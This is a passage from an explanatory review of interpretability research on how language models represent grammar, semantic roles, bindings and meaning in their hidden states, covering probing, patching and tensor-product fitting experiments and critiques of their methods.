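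They scored an intervention by the logarithm of how much it multiplied the odds of the source's continuation over the base's. A score of 7 means that the odds rose about 1,100-fold. They also varied whether the filler was a person or a thing ("who" or "what"). Their regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model implies these average scores:

| Construction | Type of filler | Change made at "the" | Change made at the verb |
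|---|---|---|---|
| used in training | same as in training | 3.97 | 11.55 |
| left out | same as in training | 2.45 | 10.83 |
| used in training | different | 2.55 | 7.09 |
| left out | different | 1.83 | 6.77 |

At the verb, a direction worked almost as well on a construction that was not used to choose it. To check whether the direction there simply means "write a full stop next", Boguraev and colleagues included sentences in which the choice between a full stop and "him" depended on whether the verb was like "ran" or like "liked". The directions transferred much less well to these sentences, and to subject–verb agreement. Interventions at "the", several words earlier, had smaller effects but still transferred.

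These results are some of the best evidence for the structure view. But switching from "who" to "what" reduced the scores at the verb far more than switching constructions did, although standard accounts of English grammar treat the difference between "who" and "what" as irrelevant. Transfer was also weak between simple sentences and ones with an extra clause, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked".

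A trained direction can have the same problem as a powerful probe, because training may find something that works for its own examples but that the model doesn't normally use. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, therefore repeated the comparison using ordinary patching, which needs no training. In Pythia-1B, the same few attention heads in the middle layers carried the information in all seven constructions. Strengthening the parts they identified also improved the model's scores on grammar tests. When they tried the trained method, its results varied a lot with new vocabulary. So the shared mechanism seems real, but the exact scores from trained directions should be treated with some caution.

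Kumon and Yanaka found no shared mechanism for the rule that "any" and "ever" need something like a negative. They suggest this is because the rule depends on meaning as well as grammar, and the two combine differently across constructions.

The amount of training text matters too. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied the trained method to a small model that had learned from about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 12. When directions were tested on the construction they were trained on, they scored 10.56 for questions like "Who did the teacher like?" and 9.79 for sentences like "The author, the teacher liked". Directions trained on questions scored 6.21 on the other construction, and those trained on the other construction scored 7.82 on questions. The model had therefore learned something general as well as something specific to each construction.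 Strong effects appeared only after about 50 million words, whereas children show some sensitivity to these sentences at around 18 months.

Some sentences of this kind sound bad even though they have both a filler and a gap. "I know what he looked down and saw" is fine, but "I know what he hates art and loves" is not, and there are many cases in between. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) reports that current models give graded judgements similar to people's. The paper's interventions suggest that the usual filler-gap mechanism starts up in all these sentences but is partly blocked in the bad ones. A learned rule that only predicted a missing object after "what" would not explain this partial blocking.

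### Better trees without better test scores

Agarwal and colleagues used three kinds of probe to recover syntax trees from 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They then checked whether the models with the most accurate trees did best on tests of grammar, as one might expect if models rely on those trees. Accuracy on the structural probe explained only about 5% of the differences in BLiMP scores, and even that could easily be chance ($p = 0.117$). For subject–verb agreement, the models with more accurate trees did slightly worse, but this result was not reliable either.

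They also checked whether the probe had found the one link that mattered, such as that between subject and verb, in individual sentences from four hard sets. In three of these sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only about 40% to 60% of sentences. If each were right half the time, independently of the other, they would match on 50%.

Two of the three tree probes did predict the scores for pairs like "themselves" and "herself". But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover similarities between words, with no grammar involved, and it too predicted the scores on one of BLiMP's grammar tests. The tree probes' isolated success could therefore easily be a coincidence.

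These results are some evidence against the strongest version of the structure view, on which a model builds a complete tree and uses it to choose each word. They are compatible with the patching results. A model needs the number of the subject to choose between "is" and "are", and Yao and colleagues found that a single direction can carry this information, whereas Agarwal's probes tested for a tree. Agarwal's experiment also involved no interventions, so it can't show that any particular model doesn't use its tree.

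### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave?

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is supposed to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. Linguists call the first object control, because the object of the main verb determines who leaves, and the second subject control, because the subject does. A model that always chose the noun nearest to "leave" would get "told" right and "promised" wrong.

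In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested seven models in three ways on 48 sentences of these two types, divided equally between English, Chinese and German. In the behavioural test, the model either answered a question about who was understood to leave or chose between two paraphrases. For the readout, they applied the model's own output matrix $W_U$ to the hidden states at each layer and compared the scores for the two names. They also trained linear probes to choose the right name, and reported the best result over all layers and several combinations of tokens.

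Their results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models include the largest gap in the study, 25.0% against 90.3%:

| Model | Task | Object control, model's answer | Subject control, model's answer | Subject control, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B Base | question | 37.5% | 70.8% | 93.1% |
| 0.6B Base | paraphrase | 75.0% | 54.2% | 93.1% |
| 0.6B Instruct | question | 58.3% | 25.0% | 90.3% |
| 0.6B Instruct | paraphrase | 70.8% | 50.0% | 90.3% |
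| 14B Instruct | question | 83.3% | 79.2% | 100% |
| 14B Instruct | paraphrase | 95.8% | 58.3% | 100% |

("Instruct" models have had further training to follow instructions, and 0.6B and 14B are their sizes in billions of parameters.)

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who is supposed to leave but often fail to use it, because they tend to answer with the nearest noun. In all seven models, the probe did at least as well as the readout, and the readout did at least as well as the model's answers. For the small Instruct model, the probe scored 83.3% over all 48 sentences, the readout 66.7% and the answers 51.0%.

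The scoring method partly explains this ordering. The probe and readout figures are each the best of many attempts, while the behavioural figure is an average of two tasks. On 48 questions with two possible answers, guessing has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so the best of 20 independent guessers would score around 63%. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so taking the best score gives a smaller advantage than this, but a best readout of 66.7% is still not very impressive. Each percentage in the table for the models' answers also comes from only 24 sentences, so 25.0% means that the model got six right.

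The nearest-noun explanation fits four of the six rows well. It doesn't fit the small Base model's answers to questions, which were much better for "promised" than for "told". The 14B model's poor result on paraphrases seems to depend on how the researchers asked. When Lu and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, the model scored 93.8% and 95.8% on subject control in two versions of the test, slightly better than it did on object control. A third scoring method, which didn't average over orders, gave 50.0% for subject control and 91.7% for object control. The model may rely on the shortcut in some formats, but it can clearly use the right information in others.

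There is also good reason to think that the small models' probes overstate how much grammar the models encode. All eight German subject-control sentences use the verb "versprach" ("promised"), and four of the eight English ones use "promised". A probe could therefore learn from its labels that these verbs go with the first noun, even if the language model had never connected them. To test this, Lu and colleagues left out every sentence with a given verb, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the sentences left out, which serves much the same purpose as a control task. The small Instruct model's score fell from 90.3% to 47.2%, while the 14B model's score, at the layer they tested, fell only from 98.6% to 97.2%.

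The test is harsh for the small models. Leaving out "versprach" removes all the German subject-control sentences, and which noun a verb like "promise" selects is partly a fact about that verb, which people also have to learn. The drop to 47.2% makes the 90.3% poor evidence that the small model has the information, though it doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

The interventions also give reason to doubt that the models use the grammar the probe found. Lu and colleagues pushed the small Instruct model's hidden states along the probe's direction, at strengths from −5 to 5, and corrected none of the 18 subject-control questions the model had got wrong. Patching in whole hidden states from other sentences did have an effect. At layer 26, states from sentences the model had answered correctly fixed 37 percentage points more of its mistakes than states from sentences it had got wrong. The probe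 had worked best several layers earlier. In the two Base models they patched, the most effective layer for patching was close to the probe's best layer, but in both Instruct models it was about ten layers later than the probe's best layer overall.

The large model is better evidence that models encode grammar, because its probe works on new verbs, but much weaker evidence that they leave it unused, because most of its mistakes disappear when the order of the options is balanced. The small model's gap between 25.0% and 90.3% is probably due more to the probe than to a preference for the nearest noun. The experiment best supports the mixed view, since the same model can choose the right or wrong person depending on how the question is asked. A sceptic can reasonably point out that the small models may never have learned what is special about "promise".

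## How models record who did what to whom

"John promised Mary to leave" and "Mary promised John to leave" contain the same words, but John is to leave in the first and Mary in the second. To distinguish them, a model has to record which name fills which role. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A small calculation shows why it arises for a system that stores words as lists of numbers.

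### Adding and multiplying word vectors

Suppose a model represents "cats" as (1, 0) and "dogs" as (0, 1). We can ignore "chase", which is the same in both sentences. The simplest way to combine the two nouns is to add them:

$$\text{cats} + \text{dogs} = (1,0) + (0,1) = (1,1) = \text{dogs} + \text{cats}.$$

If a model represents a sentence by adding up its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same representation. Longer vectors don't help, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum.

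In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each word by its role before adding. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the word's list by every number in the role's list and arranges the results in a grid. "Cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\text{cats}\otimes\text{subject} + \text{dogs}\otimes\text{object} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

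and "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\text{dogs}\otimes\text{subject} + \text{cats}\otimes\text{object} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The grids differ, and we can read the words back from them. The first column represents the subject, which is (1, 0) for "cats" in the first grid and (0, 1) for "dogs" in the second.

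A model could also learn a separate vector for every combination of noun and role, such as "cats as subject". But 10,000 nouns and 20 roles would need 200,000 vectors instead of 10,020, and nothing the model learned about "cats as subject" would carry over to "cats as object".

### Fitting the formula to real models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary neural networks learn something like Smolensky's scheme without anyone building it in. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to reproduce a hidden state $h$ with the formula

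$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b .$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for a word, $r_i$ is a vector for its role, $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a constant vector. $W$ can stretch and rotate the grid, so the hidden state need not look like one. The researchers decide in advance which word fills which role. Training then adjusts the vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring the formula's results as close as possible to the hidden states. The researchers then replace the hidden states with these results and check whether the output is still correct. DISCOVER therefore has to rebuild everything in the hidden state that matters for the output, whereas a probe only has to find one property.

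The formula could easily fail. If it holds, for example, then

$$h(\text{cats chase dogs}) - h(\text{cats chase mice}) = h(\text{birds chase dogs}) - h(\text{birds chase mice}),$$

because everything except the object cancels on each side. A model that mixed its words together in a more complicated way would break this rule.

McCoy and colleagues first tested the formula on small networks that copied or rearranged lists of letters, and it fitted these networks well. They then applied the method to seven language models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. They took the hidden state at the full stop, where a model has processed the whole sentence, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that state. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", this decoder made no mistakes with any of the models, whether it was given the hidden states or the formula's results.

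With more complicated sentences, the decoder reconstructed 71% word for word from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, but 96% from the formula's version of the same states. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the real states follow the formula only roughly and that DISCOVER removes the noise. They think this supports the view that neural networks approximate systems of symbols without exactly implementing them, which is a middle position in an old dispute.

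The decoder is a new network, so its success doesn't show that the language models use this structure. To test whether they do, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS do six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The three language tasks were to turn an active sentence into a passive one, a past-tense sentence into the present, and a statement into a yes/no question. GPT-OSS got 94% of the passives right and over 96% of the other two. The researchers then replaced its hidden states for the input sentence, at all 25 layers, with the formula's results, and had GPT-OSS answer from those. Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points.

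### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

If the formula is right, one can move a word to a new role by subtracting one term and adding another. To change "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", one would compute

$$h' = h - W(\text{clever}\otimes\text{subject adjective}) + W(\text{clever}\otimes\text{object adjective}).$$

GPT-OSS should then respond as if the input had been "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". The edit comes entirely from the formula, whereas activation patching would copy in a hidden state from that sentence.

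McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, and an average of 90.3% of edits had the intended effect. In the tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0% of the time, compared with 95.8% for a relative clause and 89.2% for a prepositional phrase. These edits changed the hidden states of later words as well as those of the word that moved. When the researchers edited only the word's own hidden states, they could still replace it with another word, but moving it to a new role worked much less well. A word's identity seems to be stored mostly at that word, and information about its role seems to spread through the rest of the sentence.

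The edits might have changed only a word's position in the sequence and not its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, the edit was meant to move "popular" to "librarian", from fifth place to eighth. The grammatical change is different, because the librarian is the object in one sentence and part of a phrase describing the tutor in the other. If the edits changed only positions, an edit made for one sentence should work on the other. In sentences with prepositional phrases, edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentence they were made for and at most 7% of the time on the other. With relative clauses, though, edits made for the other sentence sometimes worked too, in one case 61% of the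 time. GPT-OSS seems to record grammatical roles, but also to use word positions to some extent.

### New combinations and poor fits

The formula can fit well even if a network uses a separate vector for every combination, because a large enough set of word and role vectors can imitate those separate vectors. McCoy and colleagues showed this with an artificial network that gave every combination its own random vector. The formula fitted the combinations it was trained on but failed completely on new ones.

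They therefore left some combinations out when fitting the formula to real models. For instance, "scientist" might appear in the training sentences but never as the subject. If the model stored each combination separately, the formula could not predict the missing ones. For a sentence with $n$ new combinations, it could at best place the familiar words correctly and assign the rest at random, which succeeds with probability $1/n!$, or 50% for two new combinations. The formula scored 100% on GPT-OSS's three language tasks but 43% in arithmetic, so there is no evidence of systematic binding in arithmetic.

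GPT-OSS's own training data certainly included "scientist" as a subject. The experiment therefore shows how the model's hidden states are organised, not whether the model could handle a word in a role that the word never had in training.

The fit has other weak points. At full stops, roles based on word positions worked better than grammatical ones, even when the decoder's task was to write out the sentence's grammatical structure. In some models' first layers, the formula did no better than guessing on new combinations. The researchers also had to propose the roles themselves and used sentences built from templates, so it is unclear how well the formula would describe ordinary writing, such as a novel.

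Still, binding of this kind may lie behind features that look independent. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes can recover the state of the board from this model, and the researchers could rebuild those probes from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that combines them. Many of the features listed separately for a sentence could likewise share parts.

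### Agents and patients

The subject of a sentence isn't always the one who acts. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the author is the subject, but the lawyer did the saving. Linguists call the one who acts the agent and the one acted upon the patient.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, asked whether hidden states reflect these roles as strongly as human judgments do. They took sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with two others:

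- The author was saved by the lawyer.
- The author saved the lawyer.

People rated the passive sentence as more similar to the original than the sentence with the roles reversed, since the passive describes the same event. The researchers compared the sentences' hidden states in four models trained only to predict words: BERT, the small GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. In all four, the sentence with the roles reversed was closer to the original than the passive was.

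McCoy and colleagues' formula would predict this result, even though it seems to contradict their findings. Unlike the original, both of the other sentences have "author" as the subject and "lawyer" at the end. If a hidden state binds nouns to grammatical roles or positions, the nouns in both sentences differ equally from the original. The passive sentence also adds "was" and "by", so its hidden state is further from the original's. A hidden state can therefore contain everything needed to work out who saved whom, even though the hidden states of sentences about the same event are not close together.

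Denning and colleagues also looked for agents and patients in smaller parts of the hidden states. They wrote sentences in 12 patterns, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a linear classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested it on patterns it had not trained on. Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy at the best layer, which was in GPT-2, ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the patterns. For comparison, 70.3% of people rated sentences with matching roles as more similar than sentences with reversed roles.

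The classifier's task may have been unnecessarily hard because it received the difference between the two hidden states. Suppose a hidden state's value along some direction is 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Two sentences with the same giver then differ by 0, while two with different givers differ by 2 or −2, depending on which comes first. No single threshold separates 0 from both 2 and −2. Unless the pairs came in a consistent order, a low score could understate what the hidden states contain.

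The same researchers found much clearer evidence in BERT's attention heads. A classifier using the attention weights of just one head reached 79%. In most of the patterns, the attention weight from the verb to the giver was higher than from the verb to the receiver, wherever the two appeared in the sentence. BERT can evidently identify who acted, even if this has little influence on its hidden states as a whole.

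*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found more of this information in hidden states, even in very small models. Networks trained on prediction outperformed the same networks with random weights at labelling roles by 12 to 19 points on F1, a score that penalises both missed and wrong labels. Switching off the neurons most associated with agents harmed the smaller models but improved the larger ones, so there is probably no simple "agent neuron".

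The decoder's perfect scores can't be compared directly with Denning's low ones, because the decoder has six layers and trained on more than 80,000 sentences, so it could have worked out much of the answer itself. GPT-OSS's passives are better evidence. The model had to preserve the agent and patient while changing the grammar, and the sentences used people of various occupations who could plausibly act on each other. But GPT-OSS is newer than Denning's models and had further training after learning to predict text, and either difference could explain its success.

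### Finding the right drink

Some bindings have to last across several sentences. In the candle scene, a reader has to remember that the friend knows what the speaker thinks of scented candles but the giver doesn't. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler case in Llama 3 70B. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then has to answer what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers.

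Prakash and colleagues propose that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. The hidden state at "coffee" also records that this drink goes with the second character and the second container. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, attention finds the drink whose record matches and copies its marker, "second drink", to the end of the prompt. Further attention then uses the marker to retrieve the word "coffee". They call this kind of retrieval a lookback.

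To test the idea, they used a second story with the characters and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks. Its right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the hidden state at the end of this prompt into the original story, where the right answer was "coffee". When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the state contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer".

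"Beer" was the first drink in the original story, but it was not the right answer to either prompt. The researchers had therefore copied something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. If the copied state had contained "tea", or a loose association between Carla and tea, it would not explain why the model answered "beer".

The model also has to account for what each character can see. By default, it should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes Carla's cup contains. If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer becomes "coffee". Copying the hidden states of that added sentence into a story where Bob couldn't see Carla changed the answer, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying the states of the question and answer worked after layer 31. In between, the researchers had to copy both. One would expect this if the model matches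 a marker in the question with one in the earlier sentence, because changing only one would break the match.

The experiment included only cases that the model had answered correctly, 80 in all, so it explains how the model succeeds but not how often. The researchers found the same mechanism in two other models and in a different set of stories. But their stories were short and had only two characters. The text also stated outright who could see whom, whereas a reader of the candle scene has to infer who knows what.

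*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes two ways to retrieve a binding besides using markers such as "first" and "second". Given "Ann likes pie and Bob likes jam" and a question about Bob, a model could look for the second pair, as in the drink stories. It could instead look for the pair that contains "Bob", or follow a pointer that leads directly to the word "jam". The pointer fails if it is patched into a text that doesn't mention jam.

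### Following a program without seeing it run

An earlier experiment looked for information that the training text never stated. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model from scratch on 500,000 short programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the grids that resulted, but never what happened in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote produced the correct final grids.

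Jin and Rinard then trained probes to recover the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle, at each step of the program the model was writing. A linear probe reached 63.2% accuracy, and a small two-layer neural network reached 82.3%. The same kind of network predicted the state two steps ahead with 77.3% accuracy, hardly better than the 75.6% achieved by assuming that nothing would change. However, that assumption starts from the exact current state, which the probe had to infer.

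The hidden states might have contained only the grids and the program's text, and the probe itself might have learned how each instruction moves the robot. To check this, Jin and Rinard trained new probes with different meanings for the instructions. If the interpretation happened entirely in the probe, the false meanings should be about as easy to learn as the true ones. The new probes did worse, so some of the interpretation probably happened in the model.

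The probes didn't show whether the model used this information. Later experiments made more direct changes to what models had recorded about programs. When McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS's hidden states to change which function a program called, the model gave the correct output for the altered program 95% of the time. It did so 96% of the time when they changed which list the function used. GPT-OSS is a general-purpose model, so the result doesn't depend on training a small model on only one toy language.

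### Meaning or a record of form

Bender and Koller could accept most of the evidence for tensor products without changing their minds. The DISCOVER formula represents which words fill which roles, but not what a word like "cat" means. In principle, it could equally describe the nonsense sentence "The gostak distims the doshes". The formula is strong evidence against the idea that models treat a sentence as a bag of associated words, but a model that had only a very well-organised record of form could also fit it.

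The results with the robot and the drinks are harder to describe as a record of form, because the models kept track of the situation that a text describes. Karel's position halfway through a program appears nowhere in the training text. Bender and Koller proposed a test in which a model learns from code alone and then has to run it. Jin and Rinard's experiment differs slightly because its training text also included starting and final grids, and Bender and Koller had already allowed that examples of what programs do could supply some meaning.

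Beckmann and Queloz discuss a more general objection. Any system that predicts the results of a complex process well will develop internal variables that correlate with parts of that process, so a variable that correlates with Karel's position need not be about Karel's position. They answer with criteria close to Harding's and Millière's. The model must use the variable in a way that explains why the model succeeds, and on some accounts it must also be possible for the variable to misrepresent the position. Misrepresentation makes sense only if the variable has a function, and they cite an argument that training can give it one, because training keeps the internal states that help the model predict.

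Jin and Rinard's probes can't show that their model meets these criteria, because they did not change its hidden states. The drink experiment comes much closer. Changing a marker changed the answer in a specific way, and the marker explains how the model normally gets the answer right. The change also produced a recognisable error, since "beer" is what the model should say if it has mistaken the second drink for the first. But the researchers caused that error themselves. It would be more convincing to find the wrong marker in stories the model gets wrong on its own, and to correct its answer by changing the marker.

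## How grammar, meaning and context share the same hidden states

In the drink stories, the hidden state at "coffee" contains the word itself, a marker for the second drink, and a record of the character and container that go with it. It probably also contains the word's part of speech and something about the kind of text it appears in. All these properties have to fit into one list of numbers without overwriting each other. The usual explanation is superposition, and a rough calculation shows why it can work.

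### How many features fit

Suppose that each feature is a direction of length 1, and that a hidden state $h$ is the sum of the features that are active at that token. To read an active feature $f_j$, a probe or a later layer multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products:

$$f_j \cdot h = 1 + \sum_{k \neq j} f_j \cdot f_k .$$

The 1 is the signal, which would be 0 if the feature were inactive. The sum is noise from the other active features. There would be no noise if all the features were at right angles to each other. But Olmo 3's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so they have room for only 4,096 such directions.

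Random directions come close, though. In a typical list of 4,096 numbers with length 1, each number is about 1/64 in size, because 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1. Multiplying two such lists gives 4,096 products of about 1/4,096 each, roughly half of them negative. They mostly cancel, leaving a total of around

$$\sqrt{4096} \times \frac{1}{4096} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016 .$$

If 50 features are active, reading one of them gives a signal of 1 plus noise of about √49/64, or 0.11, from the other 49. A probe that counts a feature as present when the reading exceeds 0.5 would wrongly detect an absent feature about three times in a million. A model could therefore store 100,000 features in 4,096 numbers and rarely confuse them. But with 1,000 features active at once, the noise rises to 0.49, and the probe would wrongly detect about one absent feature in six. The number of features active at once matters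 most. A second meaning may need only a few more active features, so lack of room is an unlikely reason for a model to miss a joke.

All this assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. Both assumptions have some support. Templeton and colleagues found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, while hidden states usually have only thousands of numbers. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a feature for eyes that is active for the word in several languages, for the colon in ":)" and for computer code that draws eyes. But Templeton and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, a method that builds in both assumptions, so its success is weaker evidence for them than it seems. Some properties may need more than one direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, uses manifolds,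 such as curves and surfaces, to study the geometry of a counting task.

The calculation also treats all features as equally strong and their directions as random. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a few units in real models have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A feature that strong would add noise of 20/64, or 0.31, by itself. Training can also arrange directions better than chance would, for instance by giving perpendicular directions to features that often occur together.

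### Subtracting a sentence's grammar or meaning

If hidden states are sums, it should be possible to subtract the grammar of a sentence and leave its meaning, or the reverse. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried this on DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They used about 2,000 English sentences in 96 patterns of parts of speech, and matched each one with two others, as here:

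- Original: We must carefully observe the rules.
- Same pattern: We can barely see the stars.
- Same meaning: The rules must be followed with care.

To isolate a sentence's grammar, researchers averaged the hidden states of other sentences with the same grammatical pattern. Those sentences are about unrelated things, so their meanings should mostly cancel out. To isolate the original sentence's meaning, they averaged the hidden states of its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

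They then removed the part of the sentence's hidden state $X$ that lies along the average $S$:

$$X' = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\, S .$$

For example, if $X$ is (3, 1) and $S$ is (2, 0), then $X'$ is (0, 1). The component of $X$ in the direction of $S$ is gone, and the rest is unchanged.

Their main measure compares the neighbours of matched sentences. Suppose the sentence about the rules is closest to one about a recipe. If hidden states reflect grammar, the rules sentence's match, the one about the stars, should be close to the recipe sentence's match. The score is $1 - 2r/N$, where $r$ is the average rank of these expected neighbours and $N$ is the number of sentences. It is nearly 1 if the expected neighbours are always the closest and about 0 if the two sets are unrelated. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 means an average rank of about 300, so there can be many mismatches even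 when the score is high.

When Acevedo and colleagues joined the hidden states of the last six tokens end to end, the score for sentences with the same pattern was above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging the states instead, which discards the order of the tokens, lowered the score, but it stayed above 0.4. For paraphrases, the score was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and didn't clearly fall again until the last layer. Averaging raised the score for paraphrases, presumably because they put similar content in a different order.

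Removing the average for a sentence's grammar pattern lowered the grammar score substantially. Removing another pattern's average usually lowered it less, but in the middle layers the score still fell a lot when the tokens were joined, and the researchers don't know why. Removing the meaning average sharply lowered the paraphrase score, mostly in the middle layers.

Acevedo and colleagues found that removing the meaning average hardly changed the grammar score. The paraphrase score, their measure of meaning, fell when they removed the grammar average, especially in the middle layers, and it fell more than when they removed the wrong grammar average. They suggest that removing grammar also removes information that helps determine what a sentence means, such as where each noun stands relative to the verb.

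A second test gave a different result for meaning. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the sentence's pattern, and also checked how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest to it:

| Removed | Pattern identified | Paraphrase in closest three |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 85% | 85% |
| meaning | 85% | 66% |
| grammar | 10% | 90% |
| meaning of a random sentence | 85% | 83% |
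| grammar of a random pattern | 81% | 85% |

Removing grammar made paraphrases slightly easier to find. This makes some sense because the researchers had asked for paraphrases with different grammar, so removing grammar removes a difference between them. The table also reports only the best layer in each case, so it would not show damage to the middle layers if another layer was unaffected. Both tests found that grammar survives the removal of meaning. The claim that meaning depends on grammar is less secure because only one test supports it.

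Patterns of parts of speech are also an imperfect stand-in for syntax. "She cut the bread with a knife" and "She knew the man with a beard" have the same pattern, but "with a knife" describes the cutting, while "with a beard" describes the man. Acevedo and colleagues checked examples and found that most patterns corresponded to a single structure. Even so, a model could match the patterns by labelling each word separately, without linking the words to each other. The experiment is therefore better evidence about parts of speech and word order than about the trees that structural probes recover.

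Together the two averages account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the hidden states in the middle layers. The rest might include more grammar and meaning that a better method could find, or it might consist of other things. Context can't explain much of it here, because each sentence had at most ten words and stood alone. The researchers also didn't change any hidden states while the model was generating text, so the results don't show whether DeepSeek-V3 uses the information it encodes.

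### From grammar to meaning, layer by layer

Traditional language software labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom and which words referred to the same thing. In 2019 Tenney, Das and Pavlick argued that BERT had learned the same sequence by itself, because probes for the later stages relied on later layers.

The DeepSeek-V3 results partly agree, since meaning becomes detectable later than grammar. But grammar remained detectable through to the last layer, whereas in a strict pipeline one stage finishes before the next begins. The model still needs grammatical information at the last layer because the next word must fit both the grammar and the meaning. The timing also varies between models. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the similarity between paraphrases peaked earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 and then dipped.

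Training follows a similar order. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the grammar averages accounted for up to about half of the squared length of the hidden states very early in training, while the share for meaning grew gradually later. Yao and colleagues similarly found that a smaller Pythia model learned subject–verb agreement in the first 2% of its training.

### Separate circuits for grammar and for facts

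A model could also handle grammar through separate connections. The human brain seems to do something like this, so Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might benefit from separating formal and functional competence. Hanna and colleagues looked for such a separation in five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

Their five formal tasks included choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and giving the plural of an invented noun such as "trult". The five functional tasks included naming the capital of France and remembering which object is in Box F. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's parts that can do the task almost alone. They ranked the connections by their estimated effect and kept just enough to preserve 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried values from a different input. The circuits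 averaged 0.71% of a model's connections for subject–verb agreement and 3.00% for a task about the colours of objects.

If models had a single grammar system, the formal circuits should have shared many connections with each other and few with the functional ones. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in either. The median overlap was 0.15 for two formal tasks and 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. If each circuit had 100 connections, they would share about 26 in the first case and 20 in the second. Both figures are well above chance, since two random circuits that each used 2% of the model would share only about two. But the difference between them is too small to suggest a separate grammar system.

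The researchers got a different answer when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the reverse was true for functional circuits. In the version published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, they conclude that formal tasks probably share some mechanisms, even if no task needs all of them. The two results are compatible if a few connections account for most of a circuit's performance, because the overlap score counts every connection equally.

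Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because models of this size are generally poor at it, and it is hard to find a circuit for a task the model can't do. Understanding the candle remark takes social reasoning, so it remains unclear whether a model would process the hidden complaint with the same parts that supply the missing verb.

### One code for every level

Some researchers doubt that grammar and meaning are separate levels. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue that language models and the brain both encode all of language as patterns of activity across many units, in one shared space. On this view, grammar and meaning are different relations between points in that space, and the boundaries between them come from linguists.

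Their best example is the choice between "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her". Longer, more formal verbs fit the first pattern less well, so "returned her the book" sounds odd. If the description of the book is long, it tends to go last. "Gave the library the book" is less natural than "gave the book to the library", because a library isn't a person. The choice also depends on whether the conversation has been about the woman or the book. A shared space makes it easy to combine verb type, phrase length, meaning and context, because evidence of every kind can add up in the score for the next word.

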